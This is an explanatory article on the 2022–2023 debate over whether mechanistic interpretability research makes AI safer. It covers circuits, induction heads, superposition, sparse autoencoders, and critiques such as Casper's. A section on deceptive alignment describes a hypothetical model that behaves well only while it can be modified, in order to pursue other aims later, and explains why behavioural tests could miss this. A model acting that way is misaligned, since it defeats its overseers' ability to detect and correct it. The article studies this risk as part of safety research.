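# The 2022–2023 debate over whether interpretability research reduces AI risk

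## What interpretability research was, and how it was supposed to make AI safer

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. By 2022, interest in it had surged among people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Over the next two years, many of them argued about whether it was making AI safer, mostly in posts and comments on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

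Interpretability research exists because neural networks are trained rather than written by hand like ordinary software. Engineers choose an architecture and a set of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well. The resulting network can sort photographs or translate text, tasks that no one knows how to program directly. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, the researcher most closely associated with the field, said the obvious question was how the models do this.

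Most of the debate concerned one branch, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation into steps a person can follow. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the branch's aim as a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. This is much more ambitious than finding which parts of a photograph influenced a classifier's output.

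### Neurons, features and circuits

The basic vocabulary comes from work on image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took most of their examples from InceptionV1, a network that assigns photographs to categories. A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It multiplies each number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

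activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron's activation is its output for a given picture. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a wheel. In the simplest case one neuron represents one feature, but more generally a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a fixed weighted mix of the layer's neurons.

One neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1 activates strongly when the picture contains a car. Its weights connect it strongly to window detectors at the top of the patch of image it covers and to wheel detectors at the bottom, so windows above wheels increase its activation. The neuron, the window and wheel detectors, and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation.

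Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that a family of neurons detects curves. They generated images that drove the neurons' activation as high as possible, and got curves. When they rotated pictures, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. The most telling test was to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, using only their account of how the original worked. The copy behaved much like the original, which probably would not have happened if the account were mistaken. They could not rule out that the neurons also respond, rarely or weakly, to something else, and they presented their wider claims about neural networks as speculative.

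Many neurons are harder to interpret. One in a later layer of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, so it is not responding to some hidden resemblance between them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons undermine the method of reading circuits off weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one at a time.

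The car detector shows how this can happen. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron; instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Their hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

### Induction heads

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all of them are transformers, which use components called attention heads to move information from one position in the text to another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They began with transformers that had at most two layers and contained only attention heads.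 GPT-3, by contrast, has 96 layers and alternates attention with blocks of ordinary neurons, which the team said they had much less success in understanding.

Their best-known find was the induction head, an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers produce the continuation:

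1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with those records. The match is at "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

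After "sat", the same steps make the model more likely to predict "on", then "the", then "mat". The mechanism needs one head to prepare the records and another to use them, so it appears in models with two attention layers but not in models with one.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) wrote the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. They identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases could not help. They also made the broader proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the text before them gets longer. For this proposal, they counted heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Their evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 trials in which they disabled an attention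 head. They rated this evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models.

### Who did the work

This line of research developed largely through Olah's work. He studied the inner workings of image models at Google and then at OpenAI, and he founded *Distill*, an online journal for visual, explanatory machine-learning research that conferences seldom rewarded. In March 2020, *Zoom In* opened a series there called the Circuits thread. Olah then left OpenAI with the group that founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company made interpretability central from the start and applied it to language models. Anthropic began its own series, *Transformer Circuits*, in December 2021, and the announcement names the *Distill* articles as its inspiration.

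By November 2022, interpretability research had spread to several small teams. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) counts at least five organisations working on it: Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Conjecture itself, a London start-up announced that April. Redwood, a non-profit laboratory in Berkeley, combined interpretability with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) puts Redwood's research staff at 12 to 15.

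Independent researchers also contributed. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, was working independently and producing teaching material for newcomers when the podcast AXRP interviewed him (2023). He later joined DeepMind. University researchers also worked on interpretability, but were not always in touch with the safety groups. A commenter on *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* pointed to a series of papers by Geiger, Icard and Potts on testing causal explanations of networks, and suspected that safety researchers had been rediscovering some of their work.

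### Deceptive alignment

The fear that made interpretability research urgent was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is being trained or watched, while it has other aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper led by Evan Hubinger, is the source of this fear and illustrates it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own aim is to reach corner B. It will make five runs, and its trainers can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its aim and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can reach B on the other three. An agent that knew this and wanted B would therefore behave perfectly for as long as behaving badly could get it modified.

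Hubinger and his co-authors named three conditions, all of them still hypothetical in 2019. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its weights. It must have some understanding that training selects for a particular objective, and of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

Even without any deceit, a model's outputs can leave its aims undetermined. The same paper describes a button that always lights a lamp ten seconds later, where nothing else lights the lamp. A system that values pressing the button and a system that values lamplight will both press it as often as they can. More varied tests could separate those two, but they might not expose a deceptively aligned model, if one ever arose. Such a model would work out what each test rewarded and do it, so a long record of good conduct would not distinguish it from an honest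 model. Amodei compares behavioural testing for deceit to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Any difference between the honest model and the deceptive one lies in the computation behind their answers, which is why so many people concluded that somebody had to learn to read that computation.

### Nanda's longlist

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps by which a line of research would lower the risk from AI. In March 2022, Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* collected the ones he had heard. It lists 20, although he announced 19. People later argued with the post often, but he wrote it in one to three hours and called its contents scattered and early. Several entries go back to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger's account from 2019. Most of the 20 fall into five families.

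**Auditing.** Developers finish training a model, examine its internals, and deploy it only if they are confident that it is safe. Olah called this a mulligan, after the free second shot in golf. Nanda listed auditing for deception separately because he thought it would be easier. Inspecting random parts of a model might be enough to reveal a warning sign, even if nobody could understand the whole model. Developers could also audit a model partway through training and abandon a bad one before spending more on it, or train trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability to examine stronger ones. At OpenAI, Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampered with a network, for instance by making it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

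**Better training signals.** Human feedback usually rewards a model for the right answer. If trainers could see the model's internals, they could reward it for reaching that answer for the right reasons. They might add an interpretability measurement to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, or check the model at each stage of a scheme in which AI systems help to supervise other AI systems. They could also watch for misaligned aims early in training and step in before the model is capable enough to conceal them. The most speculative proposal is to penalise a model according to the length of the shortest explanation of its behaviour, in the hope of making it report what it knows. A known hazard of using measurements in training is that optimising against a measurement tends to make it less reliable.

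General principles about how networks work, and how they change with size, might let researchers forecast the behavior of systems not yet built. Nanda's example was the induction head, which forms during a short stretch of training in which in-context learning also improves sharply. This is evidence that models can gain abilities suddenly, and knowing the general principles might help researchers anticipate other sudden gains. Researchers could also test theorists' predictions by looking in existing models for the failures they described, such as deceptive alignment.

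Interpretability could help developers coordinate, because they have more reason to trust one another if they can inspect one another's systems. Inspection could also become part of the care expected of a company before it deploys a model, and regulators could write rules around it. Two more entries concern the culture of machine learning. One borrows an analogy from Olah, in which people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood do not notice that nobody has done the structural analysis.

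**Learning from the model's knowledge.** In what Olah called microscope AI, people would train a system to make predictions but never let it act. They would then study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves. Olah doubted that this could compete with AI systems that act directly, and he placed most of his hopes elsewhere.

Two entries on the list don't fit any category. The first is that interpretability would speed up all other alignment research, because researchers have more to work with if they can see why a model gave a bad answer. The other is little more than the intuition that understanding these systems would surely help. A small discussion group rated the list, placing the speeding-up of alignment research first, auditing for deception second, general auditing third and trust between developers last. Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously.

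### What has to go right for an audit to help

General auditing was also the most disputed of the highly rated entries. In the comments on the longlist Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, observed that an audit has no obvious way to win. If the model turns out to be safe, it would have been safe without the audit. If it turns out to be deadly, its developers hold it back, and someone else builds a similar one and deploys that. Put together with points from other commenters, his remark implies a chain like this:

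1. Without the audit, the developers would have deployed a dangerous model.
2. The tools reveal the danger, although the model's behaviour does not.
3. The developers take the warning seriously and do not explain it away.
4. They understand the fault well enough to avoid repeating it, or the evidence persuades other developers to hold back as well.
5. The time gained is long enough for someone to find a solution.

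Every link has to hold. If, for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. On Shah's account, using the tools during training needs only two things: that the model would otherwise have become deceptive, and that the tools prevent it. He preferred that use because it has fewer links, though he granted that the likelihood of each link also matters. A year later he added that he had understated the value of auditing, because a developer known to audit carefully gives its rivals less reason to race.

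Nanda leaned the other way. He argued that training corrects a model's outputs but gives it no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside, so even a model that is good at giving deceptive answers might have no idea how to hide from tools that read its internals. He compared the model's position to trying to deceive sophisticated aliens who could read his mind. Using the tools in training, however, would give the model that feedback. One commenter thought the analogy was backwards, because the people reading a very capable AI's mind would be more like five-year-olds.

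### The main texts, March 2022 to December 2023

- **8 March 2022:** Olsson and colleagues, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.
- **March 2022:** Nanda, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*.
- **16 June 2022:** Evan Hubinger, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*.
- **September 2022:** Anthropic, *Toy Models of Superposition*.
- **16 November 2022:** Conjecture, *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*.
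- **December 2022:** Redwood Research, posts on causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network.
- **February 2023:** Stephen Casper, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*.
- **April 2023:** Nate Soares, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*.
- **April 2023:** Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*
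- **May 2023:** Chris Olah, *Interpretability Dreams*.
- **23 May 2023:** Lee Sharkey, *'Fundamental' vs 'applied' mechanistic interpretability research*.
- **17 August 2023:** Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.
- **October 2023:** Anthropic, *Towards Monosemanticity*.
- **December 2023:** *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between Nanda and researchers at Redwood.

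## The view that superposition was the central obstacle

Auditing a network by reading its internals requires parts that can be interpreted, and neurons with several unrelated meanings are hard to interpret. Olah's team at Anthropic had explained induction heads in models built without neurons, but ordinary language models contain whole blocks of neurons, called MLP layers. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model, despite significant effort.

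The team compared a neural network to a compiled program, with weights as the instructions and activations as the variables. A reader can't understand what an instruction that adds two variables means without knowing what the variables hold. In attention-only models, the team had avoided this problem by rewriting the algebra so that the intermediate activations dropped out. The non-linear step in an MLP layer makes that impossible.

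So the team had to work out what the activations represented. The number of possible states of a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can search them all. If each state is a sum of features that people can study separately, they only need to learn the features. But if superposition was real, there would be more features than axes, so reading neurons one at a time would fail, as would using any other set of axes. Superposition therefore came to look like the central obstacle to the rest of the work.

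In June 2022 there was little evidence for the superposition hypothesis. *Softmax Linear Units* admitted that researchers often treated it as the default explanation of polysemantic neurons simply because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives.

### A network small enough to check

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network to check a theory against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore made up their own data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the originals:

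h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that feature i gets in the smaller space. Wᵀ is the same grid turned on its side. It reads each feature back by measuring how far h points along that feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, as in the neurons of InceptionV1. Training adjusts W and b to make this loss small:

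L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much an error on that feature counts.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network could represent only one feature, by setting W to [1, 0] for the first or [0, 1] for the second. Or it could set W to [1, −1], which puts the features at opposite ends of a line, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, h is positive, so the first output recovers the feature exactly and ReLU sets the negative second output to zero. If only the second feature is active, h is negative and the second output recovers it in the same way. If both features are active at full strength, h is zero and the network recovers neither.

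ReLU is essential here. Without it, the second output would be −x₁ whenever the first feature was active. That error always at least cancels the benefit of storing the extra feature, so a linear network never performs better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Whether superposition helps a network depends on sparsity, or how rarely each feature is active. The team trained networks with 20 features, five dimensions, and importance falling by 30 per cent from each feature to the next. The linear version kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As features became rarer, the ReLU version began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important features and gradually reaching the most important. In smaller experiments that isolated a single extra feature, the switch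 between storage strategies was abrupt. The team found this encouraging because it suggested that a network could have no superposition at all.

### Five features in two dimensions

With more features, the directions form regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In the pentagon, five features have directions of length one, spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. When the network reads one feature along another's direction, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the others.

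Suppose A is active with value 1. Its neighbours B and E each pick up a false 0.309, while C and D pick up −0.809, which ReLU removes anyway. A bias of −0.309 clears the false readings as well. It also takes 0.309 off A, leaving 0.691. Now suppose that A and C are both active, with B between them:

| Feature | Only A active: before bias | Only A active: output | A and C active: before bias | A and C active: output |
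|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| B | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| C | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| D | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| E | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The network loses both features that are present and outputs B, which is absent. It recovers pairs of neighbours much better. When A and B are active, each has a value of 1.309 before the bias and exactly 1 after it. Trained networks also make the directions somewhat longer than one unit, which offsets what the bias subtracts.

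How much interference between features harms the network depends on how often several are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found that a network arranged five features in a regular pentagon when each was active 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 77 per cent of inputs contain no active feature, 20 per cent contain one, and only about 2 per cent contain two or more. If each feature were active half the time, 81 per cent of inputs would contain two or more, and the pentagon would be a very poor way to store them.

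The team also tested whether a network could compute with features stored this way. They trained one to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without error. When the features were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, with some error. From this, the team conjectured that a real network is a noisy simulation of a much bigger one, most of whose neurons are inactive at any moment.

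Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, and their comments appear alongside the paper. The findings about the toy model are therefore well supported, but it is less clear how far they apply to real networks, because the experimenters chose the features, made them sparse, and in most runs made them independent of one another. They thought superposition itself would probably occur in real networks, but were much less sure that features would form the same pentagons.

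### Why a complete list of features mattered

The team wanted grounds for saying that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, so the team proposed enumerative safety, which meant listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. A complete list would let people make statements about everything the model can represent, including dangers nobody had thought to look for.

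If there were no superposition and each feature lined up with a neuron, the list of features would be the list of neurons. If the features pointed in other directions but still without superposition, researchers could find one, subtract it, and look for the next in what remained. Superposition breaks this procedure too, because subtracting one feature's direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues called any method that yields the full list of features a solution to superposition.

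*Toy Models of Superposition* expressed the hope of showing that none of a model's features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits. This would not require the model to lack such features, which even a safe model is likely to have. A model that has to represent the world will represent its unpleasant parts, and one that can summarise a spy novel presumably has some representation of lying. The claim would have to hold for every kind of input, so a partial list of features that worked on a narrow range of text would not be enough.

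In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described what he hoped to build once superposition was solved. He began by defending a bottom-up approach, since people who start with a plausible idea can easily find false support for it. For example, a researcher looking for a dog-head detector in a vision model will seem to find one in a layer that detects only snouts, fur and eyes, because a simple classifier can combine those parts to predict dog heads very accurately. Olah thought that claims about features and circuits could be checked properly, and that larger claims could then rest on them.

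Olah also had to explain how researchers would cope with the number of features. Large language models have millions of neurons, and probably far more features than that. He hoped the features would turn out to be organised. In vision models, many come in families, such as the same curve at different angles, and Softmax Linear Units had reported neurons in language models for a given word in a given language. Related features might also be more strongly connected to one another, so researchers could use the weights to find them. Superposition would hide this organisation, because the network does best by overlapping largely unrelated features. If different models learn the same features, researchers could also reuse work on one model when studying the next.

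The link to safety came only in a short passage near the end. Olah wanted to be able to say that a model will never lie. Machine learning research usually considers average performance on familiar kinds of data, but he was worried about the worst case on unfamiliar kinds. If researchers could solve both superposition and scale, he wrote, they might have a complete set of features to enumerate over. He did not promise a guarantee. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working. Critics soon argued that even a complete list of features would not support a guarantee that a model will never lie.

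### Training models without superposition

Elhage and colleagues named two main routes, and a mixture of the two. Engineers could train models that had no superposition, or take an ordinary model and recover its features afterwards. Anthropic had already tried the first. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is a change to the way an MLP layer turns its inputs into activations:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

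Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its share. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread thinly over many neurons much more than a feature on a single neuron.

On its own, the change made neurons easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm, which rescales a set of activations to a standard size, restored normal performance in models of up to about 50 billion parameters.

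To test whether the neurons were still easier to read, three of the paper's authors examined 600 of them without knowing which came from SoLU models. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages on which it fired strongly, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the 64-layer model. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain was smaller there. Perhaps the larger model's neurons represented subtler things that take more than two minutes to recognise.

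A more serious problem was that LayerNorm rescales activations, so it could amplify features that SoLU had shrunk. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. SoLU had apparently made some features clearer and hidden others, and someone who looked only at the clear ones might think they had seen everything. Performance had also recovered just when superposition became possible again, which the team called the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

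The team added a caveat after publication that is harder to answer. The raters had seen only strong activations, and later experiments made the team doubt that a neuron with one meaning when strongly activated has one meaning overall. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore weak evidence that SoLU removed polysemanticity.

By October 2023 the team had given up on this approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes going as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminates superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why with a model that has a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has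 to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features.

Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger had been more hopeful. They had reported toy models whose neurons each had one meaning and which, in at least some cases, performed no worse as a result. Bricken and colleagues, who included Jermyn and Schiefer, thought the measure of error might explain the difference. Squared error, which the superposition toy model used, can favour neurons with one meaning, but cross-entropy, which is used in the single-neuron example and to train language models, usually does not.

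### How a sparse autoencoder works

The remaining option was to recover the features from a finished model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features. The pentagon example shows why this might work. Someone who saw only the two numbers in h could plot them for thousands of inputs. Because the features are rarely active together, most of the points would fall on five rays from the centre, one for each feature. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to plot and inspect by eye, so a training procedure has to find the rays.

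Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did it as follows:

1. They ran a language model over a large collection of text and saved the activations x from one layer. Nobody labelled anything.
2. An encoder turned each x into a longer list of coefficients, c = ReLU(Mx + b). Each coefficient is the strength of one dictionary feature, and most of them should be zero.
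3. A decoder rebuilt the activations by adding up the dictionary's directions, each multiplied by its coefficient: x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …
4. Training adjusted M and b to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the coefficients, and it penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.
5. The researchers then looked at the text that activated each feature, and removed features from the model to see how its predictions changed.

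The directions f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of M, which the team kept at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. A larger α gives shorter descriptions that leave more out, and the method does not determine which value is right. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a natural stopping point and found a smooth curve, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

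Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already used sparse autoencoders to extract features from toy models soon after the superposition paper, and Sharkey was also one of Cunningham's co-authors. In May 2023, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a note on addressing superposition with dictionary learning, the general name for such methods.

### The results of autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They took activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The residual stream in Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, and the dictionary in their main comparison had twice as many features. Training a dictionary took less than an hour on a single graphics card.

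They used language models to score the features. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activation. On average, dictionary features scored well above the model's original axes and above directions from older statistical methods, at least in the early layers. By layer 4, one of the older methods did about as well, and in the last layer the advantage nearly disappeared. Individual scores were often modest. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest score was for a feature that GPT-4 described as the number 5 along with some names and nouns.

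Another experiment tested whether the model used the features. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice hands a snack to someone, a good model predicts "Bob". The team ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, then copied selected feature values from that run into the original one. This shifted the prediction towards "Vanessa" with fewer changes than copying components from principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data.

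The dictionaries also missed a good deal of information that the model used. When the team replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the model's predictions had become much less certain.

Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model more closely. It was a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they called in some sense the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features. Cunningham's team had found that many features in MLP dictionaries never activated. Bricken's team dealt with this by periodically resetting dead features to match activations that the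 dictionary reconstructed poorly.

One of their features responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron that most closely matched it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a researcher examining individual neurons would not have found the feature. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random start, its dictionary contained a nearly identical feature. The team acknowledged choosing this and a few other examples because they were easy to analyse.

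The human ratings are better evidence about the typical feature. One of the authors scored 412 samples of activity from 162 features and neurons. The rater did not know which were which, according to *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's summary for general readers. The median sample from a feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a guess about it. The samples covered weak activations as well as strong ones, which avoided the flaw in the SoLU ratings. However, the ratings were one person's judgement of a single, very small model.

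### Was it disentanglement under a new name?

Between the toy model and these results, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, objected that safety researchers had renamed a familiar problem. Machine-learning researchers had spent years studying entangled representations, in which one unit represents several factors at once, and developing methods to disentangle them. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Casper made this objection part of a wider complaint that the safety community worked in isolation and kept reinventing things.

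*Toy Models of Superposition* had already compared the two problems. Disentanglement researchers usually train image generators so that each axis of an internal space matches one major factor, such as rotation or lighting. They assume that fairly few factors matter. Superposition concerns a very large number of features, each rare and unimportant on its own. Giving each factor its own axis makes sense when there are enough axes, but the superposition hypothesis holds that there are fewer axes than features. Bricken and colleagues made the same point. Their main autoencoder had to recover 4,096 numbers from 512, which is possible only because nearly all of the 4,096 are zero.

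This answer seems good on the problem but weaker on the method. Neuroscientists were using sparse dictionaries in the 1990s, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues had applied them to a transformer language model in 2021, a year before the toy model appeared. Anthropic's papers cite much of this older work, and *Toy Models of Superposition* says outright that superposition was not a new idea. But Casper was partly right to suspect that other researchers already had the tools. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition might be one reason disentanglement had proved so difficult, which is a reason for the two groups to talk to each other more.

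### A definite target, with the question of use put off

Treating superposition as the central problem gave researchers specific experiments to try, and those experiments could fail. Few of the theories of impact on Nanda's longlist included a next experiment. Anthropic tried to remove superposition through training, learned why that did not work, and changed its approach within about 16 months. Small teams outside the large companies could also contribute, because a laptop is enough to run the toy model and one graphics card is enough to train a modest dictionary.

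Resolving superposition was still a long way from making models safe. *Softmax Linear Units* had warned that even a reliable interpretation of every neuron would leave people far from understanding a state-of-the-art model, because somebody would still have to turn millions of descriptions into an account of the whole. The two autumn 2023 papers measured whether features made sense to a reader and whether changing them had sensible effects, but neither used its dictionary to find a fault in a model. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. The distance from safety would probably not have troubled Olah, who thought that researchers would learn more at this stage by following their own taste than by reasoning backwards from safety goals.

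How much the delay mattered depends on what interpretability was for. Claiming that a model will never deceive anyone does seem to require a complete list of the model's features, and superposition is an obstacle to making one. Gaps in a dictionary are also serious for such a claim. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models know about people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and a feature for some rare and dangerous behaviour could be just as scarce in the text used to train an autoencoder. But an auditor who only wants a warning sign, or who is checking for one known concept, may need just a single direction, which can be found by simpler methods. Nobody had shown that superposition had to be solved first for those purposes.

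Later research has strengthened the case that superposition is real, and weakened the hope of a single complete list of features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore adapted Anthropic's toy model to study why larger models make fewer errors. They found that when a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, the overlap between features causes an error roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. They found the same pattern in open language models, along with signs of heavy superposition. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from full-sized models and from researchers studying a different question.

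In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey and Nanda, tested whether bigger dictionaries approach a final set of features. They trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders and found that features which had looked basic could be split further. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into pieces including scientist, Germany and famous person. Smaller dictionaries also lacked information that larger ones contained, so no size was clearly the right one. If what counts as a feature depends on the size of the dictionary, it is hard to say what a complete list of features would contain.

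Researchers have also returned to the idea of training more readable models, in a different form. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with most of their weights set to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. On simple tasks, they could then isolate small circuits whose parts often matched recognisable concepts. The models were less capable for a given size, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

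## The view that interpretability had given engineers few useful tools

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which he posted in twelve parts in February 2023, Stephen Casper mainly argued that interpretability research had produced very few tools that an engineer would choose to use. He also complained, more briefly, that safety researchers had renamed an old problem. Casper worked in the field himself, and he included one of his own papers among his examples of weak evaluation.

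With Tilman Räuker and others, Casper had written *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks. The survey found that practitioners seldom used interpretability tools in real applications, and that researchers often showed only their best examples. Tools were scarce even though there were many papers, with 5,199 listed in a database that Casper cited.

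Casper wanted interpretability to help engineers find and repair faults in models. Engineers usually check a model on a test set, which consists of examples held back from training. A test set can share the biases of the training data, so a faulty model may pass. Casper told Daniel Filan in a 2023 AXRP interview that interpretability gives engineers another way to look for faults, and that it might reveal those that appear only on very unusual inputs.

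### What an explanation should let someone do

Explanations of networks are hard to grade because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Casper proposed grading them by their uses. Suppose a researcher generates an image that strongly excites a neuron, and the image looks like a dog. That the neuron detects dogs is still only a hypothesis. Showing that it responds more to dogs than to other things is slightly better evidence, but a neuron doing something more complicated could also pass that test. Casper would be satisfied only if deleting the neuron stopped the network from recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, while it classified everything else as well as before.

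More generally, he thought a tool should help people or automated systems do at least one of these things better than the alternatives:

- predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input, for instance by finding inputs that make it fail;
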